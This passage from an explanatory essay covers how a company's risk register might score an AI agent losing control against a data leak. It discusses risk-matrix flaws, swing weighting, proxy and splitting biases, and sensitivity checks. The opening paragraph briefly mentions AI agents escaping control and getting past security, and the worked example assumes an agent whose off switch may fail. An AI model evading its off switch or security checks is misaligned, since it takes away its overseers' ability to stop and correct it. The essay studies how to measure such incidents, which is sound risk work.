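Finally, nuclear assessors can compare releases on one scale by converting different radioactive materials into equivalent amounts of iodine-131. Nobody has a similar unit for what an AI system does after it escapes control. The IAEA also excludes security-related events and deliberate attempts to expose people to radiation from INES, whereas many incidents of lost control involve an AI agent getting past security. And it warns against using the scale to compare the safety of facilities or countries, partly because countries report minor events differently. Comparing AI companies would raise the same problem if some logged every failed off switch and others logged only outages.

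### Losing the total in a matrix

Even if a company combines its scores correctly, converting the combined scores to levels can hide the difference between two incidents. On the tenfold scale used earlier, level 3 covers 10 to 100 units, so the loss of control at 14 and the leak at 12 are both level 3.

Many registers then place these levels in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can also rate the smaller of two risks higher. Suppose the likelihood bands run from 0.1% to 1% and from 1% to 10%:

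| Risk | Yearly chance | Severity | Expected harm | Likelihood band | Severity level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1% | 11 units | 0.12 units | Higher | 3 |
| B | 0.9% | 99 units | 0.89 units | Lower | 3 |

The matrix rates A as more likely than B and equally severe, although B's expected harm is more than seven times as large. Cox found that this problem is worst when the more likely risks are the less severe ones, and that a matrix can then do worse than random choice. A risk register that includes both frequent small outages and rare losses of control probably has that pattern.

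The matrix may still be useful for showing a board roughly where the large risks are, but the company should rank the risks by the underlying amounts.

### Swing weighting

When people cannot or will not put a price on losing control, the company could score the loss in days and the damage in dollars, and use weights to convert between them. The usual mistake is to ask whether control or money matters more. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) gives the example of a job seeker who says salary is their most important goal but wouldn't take a worse job for an extra 10 Finnish marks. How much salary matters in a choice depends on how much it differs between the jobs.

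In value theory, a weight therefore measures the importance of a particular change, from the worst level on a scale to the best. Swing weighting asks about that change directly. For the cloud company, it could work like this:

1. Fix the ranges. Suppose loss of control runs from 0 to 90 days, and damage from 0 to $200 million.
2. Imagine the worst of both: 90 days without control and $200 million of damage.
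3. Ask which of the two people would rather bring down to zero. If they choose the damage, that change gets 100 points.
4. Ask how much the other change is worth by comparison. Suppose bringing 90 days without control down to none is worth 20 points.
5. Divide by the total of 120. The weights are 0.833 for damage and 0.167 for loss of control.

If harm grows in proportion to both days and dollars, nine days are 10% of the range for loss of control, and the expected outage damage of $10 million is 5% of the range for damage. The combined score is 0.167 × 10 + 0.833 × 5 = 5.83, and the leak scores 0.833 × 6 = 5. The two scores have the same ratio as $14 million to $12 million, because weighting the ranges at 20 points for loss of control and 100 for damage makes 90 days worth $40 million and nine days worth $4 million.

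The weight of 0.167 is meaningful only with the ranges. If the company cut its damage range to $100 million, avoiding 90 days without control should rise from 20 points to 40, because it would still be worth $40 million. Scorers who kept it at 20 would halve the value of the nine days to 2 units and give the loss of control the same score as the leak. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested two weighting methods and found that people adjusted their weights too little when the ranges changed. A company that revises its scale should ask for the weights again and show the new ranges in the question.

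Vague ranges have produced strange results in real projects. In a wind farm study that Marttunen and colleagues discuss, one stakeholder gave a one-point change in public acceptance, on a scale of 1 to 10, seven times as much weight as a €117 million difference in investment costs. The stakeholder may really have held this view, but the weighting method did not include a question about the size of either change.

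The starting number can also influence the answers. Pöyhönen reports that people who start by giving the least important attribute 10 points tend to use multiples of ten, such as 10, 20, 40 and 70. If the same people start at 100, as in swing weighting, they may use 70, 80, 90 and 100. The least important of the four attributes then gets 21% of the total weight instead of 7%. For the cloud company, a scorer who means 20 but says 70 out of habit raises the nine days from 4 units to 14.

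The best protection is to convert the points back into money and ask the scorers whether they accept the result. A scorer who gave 70 points has implied that the company should pay $140 million to avoid 90 harmless days without control. A scorer who finds that absurd can revise the 70. Pöyhönen also recommends letting people see and revise their results as they go, although the evidence that this reduces errors comes from small experiments.

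### Overweighting a proxy

A proxy is something an assessor scores because it predicts a separate harm. Loss of control is a proxy when it is scored for the outages it may cause. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987) tested how well people weigh proxies.

Each participant valued possible pollution policies twice. The policies always differed in cost, but one set of questions also varied how much illness the pollution caused, while the other varied the level of emissions, an indirect measure of illness. Anyone who cares about emissions only because they make people ill should give the same answers in both sets, after allowing for the link between emissions and illness. For example, if someone would spend $1,000 to prevent a case of illness and a tonne of emissions causes 0.02 cases, they should spend $20 to prevent a tonne.

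Nearly all the participants gave the emissions too much weight by this standard. The bias was large enough to cause a substantial loss in a simulated policy decision. Fischer and colleagues compared three explanations. People might have used their best guess of the illness that a level of emissions would cause, imagined the worst case, or relied on a general sense of how important pollution was compared with cost. The results strongly favoured the third explanation.

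The company's scorers could easily do the same. A scorer who is asked about losing control of the agent may reason that control is very important and answer 15 units, even though the added chance of an outage justifies only 10. This is a reason to score the outage directly and leave loss of control out of its score.

But the experiment does not show that every high score for control is a mistake. Fischer and colleagues could treat the extra weight on emissions as an error because they assumed illness was what ultimately mattered. Control may also matter in itself. If people would pay 15 units for it and the outages account for 10, the other 5 could reflect error, intrinsic value or both. The company would have to change the stated outage cost, as in the vignette check, to find out more.

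### Dividing a score into parts

A combination rule can meet the splitting demand in theory and still fail it in practice, because people set the weights. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked participants to weight three to six attributes grouped under three objectives, so some objectives appeared in more detail than others. Participants gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts. This happened with several weighting techniques, though somewhat less with those that derived weights from judgments of whole options. Weber and colleagues suggest that the effect arises because attributes come to mind more easily when they are spelled out.

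A register with one line for loss of control and five for its effects may therefore shift weight towards the effects. Warning the scorers may not prevent this. In the review by Marttunen and colleagues, all five experiments on splitting found a difference in weights, and some found it even when researchers had told participants to avoid it.

Averages can hide how much the effect of splitting a branch varies between people. In Pöyhönen's data, the average weight of one branch was about 0.5 when it was undivided and 0.64 when it was divided into four. But one participant in that average moved only from 0.77 to 0.79, and for some people splitting lowered the weight. A company with five scorers should look at each person's answers before it corrects the average.

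Marttunen and colleagues examined 61 projects on real environmental and energy decisions, most of which had asked people to weight broad objectives first and then divide each weight among the objective's parts. In 71% of the 103 sets of weights they compared, the average weight per part was higher in the objective with the fewest parts than in the one with the most. People seem not to have given objectives with more parts enough extra weight to allow for everything in them.

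If scorers first divide their weight between "loss" and "effects", the intrinsic component could gain, because the single item under "loss" gets that branch's whole share while outages, leaks, deleted data and distress split the other. If scorers weight all the items in one list, the detailed effects may gain instead. The same people could therefore give different weights depending on the form's layout. These projects were not controlled experiments, however, and the people involved may have had good reasons to care more about the items in small branches.

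*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, by Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), proposes a way to correct such weights. It assumes that people start by weighting everything in a group equally and then adjust too little towards their true weights. Suppose a scorer's true weight for loss of control is one sixth, as in the swing example, but they move only two thirds of the way there from the equal share of one half. They will state a weight of 0.278, which makes the nine days worth 7.7 units instead of 4. Someone who knew that the scorer had moved two thirds of the way could calculate the true weight from the stated one.

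The company would have to estimate that fraction, and the theory behind it is disputed. Marttunen and colleagues found no evidence that people in their projects tended to weight objectives equally. In projects with two to four main objectives, the lowest weight averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43.

*Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk* (Guhling and Römeis, 2026) reports a related effect in choices between gambles. In the experiment, 400 online participants saw tables in which each column was a possible event, with its probability and payoffs. Splitting an event that favoured the safer option into two columns, without changing its total probability or payoffs, raised the share of participants who chose that option by about 19.5 percentage points. A further split added 6 to 7 points, and more splits added little. Moving part of the event to the far right of the table reduced the effect by about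 9 points.

This experiment split events instead of attributes, so it doesn't directly replicate the 1988 study. It is more relevant to the list of end states. If the company divides "control lost, outage" into five rows by type of outage, a manager who judges the list by eye may treat that outcome as more likely or more important. The split won't change the expected harm if the company calculates it from the probabilities. The company could also show managers the list in two different orders and check whether their decisions change.

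### How far the ranking can be trusted

The company can check how much its choice of weights matters by finding where the loss of control and the leak would tie. Each row of the table changes only one figure.

| Figure | Current value | Value at which the risks tie |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic weight, with weights summing to 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Intrinsic component | 4 units | 2 units |
| Consequence component | 10 units | 8 units |
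| Expected damage from the leak | 12 units | 14 units |
| Yearly chance of losing control | 2% | 1.7% |

The loss of control ranks first for any intrinsic weight above one third, including equal weights, which give the same order as the plain sum. People at the company can therefore disagree a good deal about the value of control without changing the order. The order is much more sensitive to errors in the estimated likelihood of the loss. If the true chance is 1.6% a year, the leak ranks first, and few companies can estimate the chance that an off switch will fail that precisely.

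The check can also show that the weight hardly affects the ranking. If the welfare system has an intrinsic component of 40 units and a consequence component of 10, it ranks above a leak that scores 12 units at any intrinsic weight above about 5%. People who disagree strongly about the value of control would still agree on the ranking.

Changing one figure at a time can make a ranking look more reliable than it is, because several figures may be wrong at once. Suppose the company's scorers put the intrinsic component between 1 and 8 units, and its experts the consequence component between 2.5 and 28. The severity of the loss of control is then between 3.5 and 36 units. The leak ranks first if the consequence component is 2.5, even with an intrinsic component of 8, while the loss of control ranks first if the consequence component is 28, even with an intrinsic component of zero. The company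 would therefore learn more from a better estimate of outages than from another discussion of weights.

The order may not matter either. If repairing the off switch costs $50,000 and preventing the leak costs $3 million, the company can compare each price with the harm avoided, and the repair is clearly the better purchase whether the loss of control scores 10 units or 14. Where the order does affect a decision, the register entry could read: "Loss of control ranks above the payment-data leak at any intrinsic weight over one third, if both are equally likely and the outage estimate of 10 units holds."
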